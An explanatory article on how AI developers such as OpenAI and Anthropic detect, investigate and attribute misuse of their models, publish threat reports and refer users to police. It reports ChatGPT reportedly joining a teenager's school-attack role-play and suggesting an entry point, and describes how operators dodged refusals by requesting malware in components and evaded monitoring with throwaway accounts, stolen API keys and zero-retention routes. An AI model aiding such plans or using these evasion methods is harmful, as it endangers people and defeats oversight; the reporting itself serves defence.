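# How AI developers monitor accounts for misuse, publish threat reports and refer users to the authorities

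## What account monitoring, threat reports and referrals are

Companies that offer AI systems over the internet monitor how people use them. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Microsoft (Copilot) look for accounts used by state-backed hackers, covert propagandists, fraudsters or people planning violence. They close the accounts they find. They also publish reports on some of their findings, share technical details with other companies, and sometimes give a user's details to the police.

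Account-level monitoring means examining how one account, or a group of linked accounts, is used over time. Developers use "threat actor", a term from computer security, for a person or group they judge to be using their service for hostile or criminal purposes.

### Why the developer can see what users ask

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text travels to servers that OpenAI controls, where the model computes an answer that is sent back. Every prompt and reply therefore passes through the company's systems, along with details such as the account's email address and the hours when its owner is active. Investigators use both the conversations and these details. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes how investigators matched the email address behind one ChatGPT account to an address that had reportedly sent phishing messages (emails that trick people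 into giving up passwords or installing malware). They also found that another cluster of accounts was active at hours consistent with East Asian time zones.

Automated tools sort this traffic first, and staff then look at what the tools flag rather than reading all of it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists four kinds of tool: classifiers, which score text or behaviour for signs of a given kind of misuse; reasoning models; blocklists; and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material.

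A developer can see a user's request for a piece of code but not what the user does with the code afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 report that it cannot verify activity off its own platform. Developers also cannot see what the same person asks a competitor's model. In one case, Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT how to further automate their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, and OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead. If a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and the developer cannot monitor how it is used.

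### How watching an account differs from refusing a request

Developers also train their models to decline some requests. The model refuses within seconds, without human involvement, based on what the user has written in the conversation. The account stays open, and the user can rephrase the request or ask for less.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious software from a group of Russian-speaking malware developers, so they asked for components instead: code to convert a compiled program into a form that runs directly in memory, code to read the passwords a browser stores, and a small tool for sending files to a Telegram account. Honest programmers ask for such things too, and OpenAI places these requests in a "gray zone" where the text alone does not show whether the user means harm. But the group ran several accounts, returned to the same code in conversation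 after conversation, and posted evidence of its work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. OpenAI banned the accounts because of this pattern, though hardly any single request would have justified a ban.

Automated systems can also flag innocent users. A message about killing someone may come from a novelist, a history student or a frightened relative, and a reviewer who can read the surrounding conversation has a better chance of telling which. OpenAI says this is why trained staff review automated flags before any decision is made. But this review exposes more of the user's private conversation, which is a major source of disagreement over monitoring.

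### What can follow a flag or a legal order

**A ban** is the developer's decision alone. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones. The user finds out, if only because the service stops working, and can appeal by email or through customer support. *Transparency and content moderation* says that OpenAI will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. Outsiders usually don't hear about a ban. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. Anthropic seems to be similar. It based one analysis of hacking on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, far more than the cases it has described in public.

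A **threat report** is a developer's public account of misuse that it found and stopped. The developer chooses which cases to publish, when, and in how much detail. The report describes how an operation worked and, where the evidence allows, who the developer thinks was behind it (known as attribution). Some reports give much more detail than others. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes hackers' aliases, the names of their malware and a web domain that imitated the French national police. OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 on a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign gave neither the number of accounts nor the identity of the ultimate operators, as CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found,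 not typical misuse, so they don't show how common misuse is.

**Sharing indicators.** An indicator is a technical trace of an operation, such as a domain, an account name or an IP address. One company's security team can choose to share it with another's, which can then search its own systems for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a two-way exchange in which WhatsApp supplied the lead on a scam network in Cambodia, and OpenAI investigated the network's use of ChatGPT, then sent further signals to industry partners and the authorities. The public may hear of such an exchange months later or not at all. Published reports can also help companies link operations. OpenAI credits Anthropic's reporting with showing it that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

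In a **referral**, the developer decides, without a court order, to tell the police or another authority who a user is, as far as the company knows, and what in the conversations caused alarm. The user may learn of it only when officers arrive. BusinessToday's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's systems flagged a woman's entry, a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and reported it, and sheriff's deputies detained her at her home. She is charged with making a written threat of violence. The term also covers the less contentious practice of giving authorities intelligence on foreign operations. BusinessToday's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* (2026) says that OpenAI gave the relevant authorities information on both campaigns described in its October 2026 report.

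In **compelled disclosure**, the state demands a user's data and the company responds. Under its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) asks American authorities for a subpoena, court order or search warrant before it hands over records other than content, and for a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over conversations. It supplies only the data that the order specifies. It also promises to notify the user beforehand, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. The policy applies this promise to government demands, not to referrals. The police may seek the records of someone whose account was never flagged.

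Emergency requests fall between the last two. The police believe that someone may die or be seriously injured before they can get an order, so they ask for the information without one, and the company decides whether to comply.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests between January and June 2026: 620 for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. The only figure for referrals is over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI gave no baseline for it. If governments kept up their pace into the summer, OpenAI volunteered information about half as often as authorities requested it. This comparison is rough, since one request can name several accounts and the figures count requests received, not disclosures made, but referrals no longer look rare compared with ordinary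 legal requests.

Reports of child sexual abuse material go through a separate channel and are much more numerous. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for this material. US law requires providers to report the material once they know of it, so these reports are neither referrals in the sense above nor responses to a particular order.

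### The first disclosure, February 2024

Public threat reporting by AI developers began on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft published matching reports on how hackers with ties to four governments had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft's threat intelligence unit was already following more than 300 groups, 160 of them tied to states, and knew the servers and online identities that many of them used. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the unit observed activity from this infrastructure and passed what it saw to OpenAI, which looked for abuse of its platform. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that it had closed the accounts it identified. The names in the table are Microsoft's labels.

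| Group | Affiliation, as the companies judged it | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia, military intelligence | Research into satellite communication and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific; reading up on known software flaws; drafting phishing text |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, one of them aimed at prominent feminists; code for apps and websites; ways to evade detection |
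| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; debugging; text likely meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and notable people; fixing code |

Most of this use was office work. Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to the use of a search engine, and reported that the model had declined to help the group with code that looked malicious. It wrote that its joint research with OpenAI had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, gave hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what other public tools offered. *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (Bajak, 2024) quoted one commentator who thought it obvious that bad actors would be using language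 models.

The disclosure set a pattern for later work. Microsoft committed to act against threat actors on its own AI services, notify other providers when it saw such actors using their AI, exchange information with others in the field, and tell the public what it had done. OpenAI made similar promises about state-affiliated actors. Microsoft's four principles correspond fairly closely to bans, shared indicators and threat reports. They do not include telling the police about an individual user, a practice that came to public attention later and separately.

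### From threat reports to the dispute over referrals

OpenAI followed in May 2024 with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), a report on organised attempts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI concluded that its services had not significantly increased these campaigns' audiences. Anthropic published its first threat report in March 2025 and others in August and November of that year. Google had also begun publishing reports by June 2025, when OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) welcomed recent ones from Google and Anthropic.

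In October 2025, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. A network is a cluster of accounts of no fixed size, and the total excludes any networks the company disrupted without reporting them.

Up to then, OpenAI's finding on hacking had barely changed: threat actors were adding AI to old methods to work faster. Anthropic's later reports are more worrying. In November 2025 it described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. In September 2026 it wrote that in most of the hacking operations it was now reporting, AI had carried out or coordinated the work while humans chose the targets and reviewed what had been stolen. The following month OpenAI reported, for the first time, evidence that an influence operation had prompted politicians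 in several countries to comment publicly.

Referrals drew public attention in August 2025, when OpenAI mentioned in a long post about mental health that reviewers might pass a conversation to the police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, reported widespread anger that the company was scanning conversations for this purpose. In 2026 the complaint was instead that OpenAI had failed to alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not reporting an account that the company had banned months before its owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province sued OpenAI, as did Florida, which alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to real-world harms, including a shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI has since promised regular figures, and Engadget's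 *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026) reports that a first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, with updates every six months.

The developers say that closing hostile accounts and publishing the findings helps others recognise the same threats. Some critics want developers to go to the police sooner and more often, while others want what people tell a chatbot to stay confidential in all but the rarest cases. A third group doubts the reports, because each company investigates its own service and chooses what to disclose. This group also questions whether bans achieve much, since a banned operator may just open another account.

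## How developers find, investigate and attribute misuse

A company has to notice an account, work out what it is used for and decide who is behind it before it can ban the account, write about it or report its owner. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's case studies follow much the same steps. These overlap because investigators often find more accounts while still working out who runs the first.

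### How an account comes to notice

The developer sets the classifier score at which the system blocks a reply, queues the account for a reviewer, or does both. A lower threshold catches more misuse but produces more false positives, in which innocent users are flagged.

Most classifiers analyse text, but a probe analyses the model's internal activity. While a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what the text is about. Engineers can train a small classifier to recognise the patterns in these numbers that go with, for instance, writing malware. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the numbers anyway. But neither a probe nor the text of the request can establish what a piece of code is for.

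A developer can also have a model summarize each conversation in a few lines, then let staff search the summaries or group similar ones. If fifty accounts each ask for a batch of political comments, the requests may seem suspicious only when staff see them together. Staff don't have to read most conversations in full, but a summary can leave out an important detail.

Anthropic seldom discloses which tool first detected the misuse. It credits its own detection or investigations for finding seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. It found the other two through tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that follows the Russian mercenary group, had exposed a Wagner-founded radio station in the Central African Republic. Its tip led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, who was using Claude to produce the station's propaganda. OpenAI supplied the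 second tip, about someone in Kenya who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban.

Developers also get leads from outside the company. After hearing from Meta, OpenAI found a Chinese operation that was posting on both sides of American political arguments. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Anthropic started from public reporting, then exchanged information privately with other investigators, and found a large number of accounts belonging to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

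### What reviewers do with a flag

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help vaccine developers, and the application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had already blocked every related request, Anthropic investigated because of the combination of subject and institution. It found a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

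Reviewers can't always determine what a user intends. Another researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a program for designing new molecules from them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same program could have designed paralysing agents. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, and wrote that it did not claim the scientists in any of the report's five biology cases meant harm. So a developer may ban an account because of where the user is, without having established a harmful purpose.

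In other cases the purpose becomes clear from the account as a whole. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all of which are ordinary office work. He also used it to write briefings for his director on how to get around European trade controls.

Even a complete conversation may look innocent. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 Claude-powered personas on its dating apps, and in two weeks they talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions given to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service. Investigators had to look at the apps themselves, because no single exchange revealed that the studio advertised its service as fully human or how it made money from the deception.

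### How investigators link accounts

Once one account looks suspicious, investigators search for others that the same people control. They compare registration details, network addresses, files and working habits. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for supporters of the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024. Anthropic also connected two of its Chinese police and security cases because both involved the same exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location by sending traffic through another computer.

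Some operators leave investigators very little evidence. A Russian speaker was behind malware that OpenAI named ScopeCreep, and used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement before abandoning it. OpenAI still found the accounts through its large-scale screening for hacking. The operator had pasted error messages and code into ChatGPT for help, which exposed the tools and the servers that controlled them.

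Developers may link accounts to a misuse case even if those accounts were not used for the misuse. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was building software for attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic wrote that in its weapons-development cases it banned every account it could link to the actor, which would include those eight.

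### The signals, and how each can mislead

**Content** is often the most informative evidence, because operators use the chatbot to write internal documents. The operators of one Chinese propaganda campaign had ChatGPT draft a performance review of their own work. The review described how they had set up the operation, including logging in to each fake account, and OpenAI found that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the description. Operators can also exaggerate in such documents. Another Chinese network claimed to use machine learning and automated data collection to run fake campaigns and recruit intelligence sources, but OpenAI could find only nine X accounts and one website.

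**Users' statements about themselves** have the same weakness. One person behind the performance review claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department, which OpenAI could not verify. Someone who used Claude to write specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector, but Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence company. Such statements are more useful when other evidence supports them. Three Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but kept naming their institutions in conversation. Anthropic checked those statements against official branding on their documents and public information about the people involved.

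**Language** mistakes used to expose foreign operators. AI removes many of them from the finished text, so investigators look at the language of the prompts. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach potential informants in Syrian dialect, but wrote the instructions in Chinese. Vocabulary can further narrow down who the operators are. The users behind one campaign against American tariffs asked about petitioning, crowd movements and "police-related incidents", terms that fit China's public security system, but OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) did not name an institution. Language alone cannot establish nationality either. A supposedly Turkish consultancy left the Chinese for "contact us" in a menu on its English website. The characters, as OpenAI prints them, are traditional, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong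 but not on the mainland, so they point to a Chinese speaker but don't identify a government.

**Working hours** suggest a time zone and, if activity drops at weekends, that the operators work in an office. The accounts connected with that consultancy were mostly active during the mainland Chinese business day. But Taiwan, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia share that time zone, and some people work at night. Operators can also learn from what investigators publish. In 2022 Meta reported that a Chinese network posted during Chinese working hours, when most Americans were asleep. By 2025 the same network was asking ChatGPT for the best times to post, which OpenAI took as a possible sign that it was adapting.

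**Network and payment data** can link accounts even when their users never mention one another. They can also link unrelated people, since strangers share VPNs and proxies, the intermediary computers that forward traffic. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. It then found that some of those accounts were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese AI developers. Payment cards can also mislead investigators, because networks that resell access use fake and stolen cards, and stolen cards carry their victims' names.

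**Reused templates** can help identify an operator. A Kenyan operator asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, always with the same instructions to make them sound spontaneous. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, which suggested a marketer for hire more than a party activist. But different operators can share a template by copying it, buying it or learning it from someone else. Hackers with no connection to each other now download the same public attack software, and one propagandist was preparing a course to teach his workflow.

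Investigators once took a technically sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was involved. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign, because AI has given lone hackers abilities that used to require a team.

### Deciding who is responsible

Investigators also compare their findings with published research. Some of the accounts in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) overlapped with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. An overlap may mean that two teams have found the same people, or that different people share a tool, a supplier or an image. An X account in the tariff campaign had posted images of the Philippine president that also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI judged that this wasn't enough to link the campaign to that operation conclusively.

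Identifying who ordered the work is harder than identifying who controls an account. Investigators may know that one person controls several accounts without knowing that person's employer, or know the employer but not the client. Companies express these differences as levels of confidence. In one Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a government contractor rather than part of the government. In the case of the Syrian informants, it had low confidence that a contractor was involved. These labels are the company's own judgements, not measured error rates, so a reader cannot convert "medium" into a probability.

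### One case worked through: GTG-54002

Anthropic labels each group it tracks with a number that begins with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". GTG-54002 was a network of about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Each site had its own X account, and at least 250 other X accounts posted comments to promote the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

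The first public sign of coordination that Anthropic describes came on 11 September 2025, when sites in the network published almost identical articles within three minutes about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, with the tone adjusted for different regions. This would have proved little by itself, because independent newsrooms also run the same agency story, sometimes within minutes of each other.

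The other evidence made coincidence much less likely. Someone in France had registered the sites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran from a single installation. Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July of that year, and many had AI-generated profile photos. The journalists named on the articles did not exist.

Anthropic could also see one Claude account producing the articles through requests in a fixed format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the same site. Some requests were for original articles, and others were for rewrites of a real journalist's story with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. Investigators used the shared installation to connect the roughly 70 sites to this account, and they traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

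Anthropic explains in some detail how it linked the websites to the account, but not how it linked the account to LKM. The second link could have come from a payment, a registered name, the domain records or something the user wrote, and some of these would be stronger evidence than others. Outsiders can inspect the websites but have to take Anthropic's naming of the company largely on trust.

Anthropic could not confirm who commissioned the work and found no evidence that any government directed it. The network supported different political sides in different countries, which fits an agency that works for any paying client. Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had an interest in the Congo conflict, and points to 318 articles about the country that typically took its government's side. Those articles were under 4 per cent of the total, a small share for one of the network's main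 targets. The audience is better evidence of such an interest, because most of the fake personas following the sites' X accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo, and the network's Congo page became its most popular.

Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The articles had appeared on several sites and on X, but few real people seemed to have engaged with them. The company describes the disruption as early, which is true in the sense that the network had no real audience yet. But the report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the account apparently kept working for at least eleven weeks after the Congo articles appeared.

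### From the ban to new detection rules

Anthropic banned the account and its associated organisation. It then shared a sample of the domains and the identifier of the common installation, so that hosting companies and social networks could look for the other domains.

Developers turn their findings from an investigation into rules about behaviour, to catch operators who sign up again. The investigation of GTG-54002 led to new detection methods based on the operation's habits. After an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in 2025, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of attack, along with a second detection method for its routine screening. The company's study of 832 banned hacking accounts used similar casework to look for wider patterns.

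A developer can respond to suspected misuse without immediately banning the account. Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it does not serve. Users who fail to do so lose access. This lets an honest customer who was flagged for using a VPN keep their access, but only by handing over more personal information.

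New rules can also repeat the mistakes of the investigation that produced them. A rule based on large batches of short political posts would flag campaign staff and advertising agencies as well as propagandists, because format alone does not distinguish covert influence from open persuasion.

### What each company can see

An AI developer can catch an influence operation during planning, while a social network usually notices it once the posts are circulating. After publication, the social network can see more than the developer. Anthropic writes that it loses visibility when an operation goes live and then relies on public research and data from other companies. OpenAI can match a post on X to text that ChatGPT produced, but only X can see who logged in to publish it.

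Google and Microsoft run more of the services that such operations depend on. The Bangladeshi operator kept his videos in Google Drive and used a script to schedule their release on YouTube. Anthropic had the prompts that produced the stories, but it could not identify the channels that had published the whole output. Google would have been better placed to identify them because it owns both the storage service and the video platform. The dating-app studio also used Google's cloud, and Anthropic gave Google and Apple details of how the apps evaded store review. Google also owns Mandiant, a security firm that investigates hacking and propaganda campaigns. Mandiant investigated a 2022 campaign against rare-earth mining companies, and OpenAI later compared that campaign with attacks on its own reputation.

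Microsoft is especially well placed to detect hacking because it runs Windows, business email and a large cloud service, and sells security software that reports attacks on customers' computers. In 2024 this let it give OpenAI leads on state-backed hackers from infrastructure it already monitored. In 2026 Anthropic watched a suspected Russian espionage group use Claude to build phishing tools and rework its malware whenever security products detected it. The group also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to infect their devices. Microsoft published its own report on the Wi-Fi method that July.

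Contracts and privacy law restrict what a company's staff, including its investigators, can read or do with a customer's email or files, even when the company owns those services. A company that combined a person's messages, documents and AI conversations would find some threat actors sooner, but it would also learn far more about any innocent user it flagged.

### Where developers cannot look

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep their prompts and replies. These agreements protect confidential material at hospitals, law firms and other companies. A classifier can still score each request as it passes, but reviewers cannot read the conversation afterwards. The platform behind the chikungunya application sent its users' requests through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic learned about the platform partly because the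 platform's developers also used Claude outside that service. After the bans, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention agreements. Anthropic now argues that safe access to its most advanced biology capabilities requires keeping some data.

An attacker using a stolen API key looks to the developer like a legitimate customer who has started to behave strangely. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a paid service, which bills the key's owner. If the developer acts too quickly, it cuts off the victim, but if it trusts the customer's good record, the attack continues. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on other people's keys, mixing his requests with the owners' normal traffic.

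Investigators can't assume that an account belongs to one person or organisation, because a reseller may use one account to serve many customers. Anthropic investigated one account over research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and found that it served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer's misuse could make all the others look guilty, and their ordinary questions could hide the misuse.

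Users may not know which company is receiving their conversations. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One request came from a user who was probably linked to the Chinese military and thought he was giving surveillance footage to Moonshot's own model. The forwarding let Anthropic see activity that it normally wouldn't have seen, but the account details pointed to the wrong people and countries.

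OpenAI noted in February 2026 that threat actors may also use different models at different stages of their work. Developers cannot monitor those who run a model on their own hardware. OpenAI has found that China's strategy for covert online operations favours Chinese models run locally, but could not determine why two propaganda teams had used ChatGPT instead. The users whom American companies catch may therefore work differently from most such operators.

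In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and uses a model running on the service's own computers to write intelligence files. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended his use of Claude for design and engineering but did not affect the system already in operation.

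## When each developer tells the police about a user

A ban removes a user's access to one company's model but does not stop someone who already has a weapon and a target, so developers sometimes also contact the police. For threats of violence, the company's staff judge how dangerous the user is and decide whether to call. Different thresholds apply to child sexual abuse material and to intelligence on state-backed operations.

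### How OpenAI's criteria changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) drew attention to referrals in August 2025. It allowed them only when a small team of trained reviewers judged that there was "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI was "currently" not referring users at risk of harming themselves, to respect their privacy.

The next month, OpenAI made an exception for teenagers. According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the company said it might alert the police to an imminent threat to life if it could not reach a parent.

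Two cases from that period show how OpenAI decided whether to report a user. Mint, an Indian newspaper, relayed a Wall Street Journal report about a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which OpenAI staff reviewed around ten cases to settle the criteria. OpenAI had contacted the police about a Tennessee high-school student whose conversations with ChatGPT looked like preparations for a shooting at a school. It did not report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school, although he had uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. The deciding factor seems to have been that the Tennessee student appeared to be making a plan, while the Texas teenager presented his as a fantasy. Employees knew of no violence by the Texas teenager since.

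OpenAI described looser criteria in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025. She said OpenAI had since revised its criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

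If someone described shootings for several days but never mentioned a place or a date, a reviewer looking for a plan would find little. Under the revised criteria, the reviewer can consider the user's state of mind, past behaviour or access to weapons, if the conversations reveal them. The danger must still be imminent, but the reviewer now makes more of a judgement about the person.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company already knew what the user had gone on to do when it said this, so the statement is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a similar account before any attack. OpenAI had begun working with the experts several months before the letter. If the new criteria were already in force at the time of the shooting, the company had not applied them to this account, which it had banned under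 the old ones.

In April 2026 OpenAI repeated the revised criteria in firmer language. It said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", whereas in 2025 it had said only that it "may" do so. For users who might harm themselves, the April statement describes crisis helplines, notices to the parents of teenagers and a planned feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact, but it does not mention the police.

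### What Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish

Anthropic's published wording permits the company to disclose data but does not commit it to doing so. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026, which allows Anthropic to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

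Anthropic has also published a narrower standard. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 refers to emergency disclosures where there is "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse could meet the broader standard but not this one. Press accounts of the Florida case have cited both standards, so a user can't easily tell which one Anthropic's reviewers apply.

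| | OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI, April 2026 | Anthropic's privacy policy, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious physical harm to others | Harm to others | Serious harm to any person or to property |
| Must it be imminent? | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| What reviewers need | A finding that the threat is imminent | A credible risk, even without a stated target, means and timing | A good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary |
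| What the company then does | "May refer" | "Notify" | "May share" |

Anthropic's wording is the broadest. It covers property and does not require imminence, and "any person" could include the user. The wording does not show how often the company uses this permission. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or against what threshold. Brinsa is a consultant who writes critically about chatbots, but the policy language quoted in news reports supports his objection.

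Google and Microsoft have company-wide terms that cover email and cloud storage as well as chatbots. Both companies have for years reserved the right to disclose data to prevent death or serious injury. This is also only a permission, and it doesn't specify what in a Gemini or Copilot conversation would lead staff to call the police. The recent American cases that Tom's Hardware collected in October 2026 all involved ChatGPT or Claude. That may reflect which referrals reach the press more than how often each company makes them.

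### From the flag to the police

An OpenAI reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on. A limited number of cases go to a second, more detailed investigation, where staff assess the level of risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". Its April statement does not say what the criteria are. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases before OpenAI decides whether to notify the police.

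According to the arrest report, as Constantin describes it, the Florida woman who used Claude as a diary wrote on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. The statements went to human review because of their severity. After her arrest, an intelligence detective took over the case. Prosecutors had filed a felony charge by 30 September, four days after the first message.

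Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for "key phrases" and potentially threatening content. That description may simplify the system, since classifiers can also score whole passages. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case when these reports appeared.

If the user lives abroad, the report may pass through several agencies. On 24 November 2026 a man in Namyangju, near Seoul, became angry with Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. Anthropic told the FBI, which contacted South Korea's National Police Agency. Local officers searched his home on 2 December while a tactical unit stood by. The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that they found no dangerous materials and that the threat had apparently been a joke.

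Reports citing police say that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately, so most of the eight days between the message and the search probably passed after the referral. That delay would have left plenty of time for an imminent attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would give Canada a quicker route by setting up direct points of contact with Canadian police for referrals about possible violence.

South Korean police ended their inquiry at the apartment after deciding the man posed no danger. The Straits Times reported that the case was closed, but International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reported that police were still considering whether a threat typed to a chatbot could support a criminal charge.

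### What data the police receive

Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April statement lists the data that accompanies a referral. The known cases suggest that it varies.

In the South Korean case, Anthropic sent the FBI the man's threatening messages and some information about him. International Business Times UK notes that the reports do not specify which details the company supplied, or whether it included earlier parts of the conversation and Claude's replies. Police found his home by tracing an IP address, but it is unclear whether Anthropic provided the IP address.

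OpenAI gave the FBI information about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested the man. They say that for two months he discussed with ChatGPT how he planned to kill his son, aged eight, and to attack officers. He denies guilt. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's queries and not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not tell from OpenAI's material whether the model had discouraged him, asked him leading questions or treated the conversation as fiction. In the Texas case, ChatGPT reportedly joined in the role-play and suggested where the boy should enter the building, so a record of only the boy's messages would have been seriously incomplete.

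Anthropic shared even less with the police in San Francisco. In August 2026 it told them that a user had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it refused to show them the messages, citing internal policy. Boguslaw reports this detail in the American Prospect, citing the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. Withholding the messages protects the user's privacy in one sense, because officers would normally need a legal order to read them. But it also means officers must assess the threat from the description of a company whose own staff were the alleged targets.

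### Anthropic's reported referrals

Three Anthropic referrals have become public: the Florida case, the South Korean case and the report to the San Francisco police. The quality of the evidence varies. Tom's Hardware found the felony charge in the Florida court records, although the arrest report was not yet in the court file. The Standard obtained the San Francisco police report and spoke to the user. The South Korean police confirmed their search to the news agency AFP, but the account of what Anthropic sent comes from local reports.

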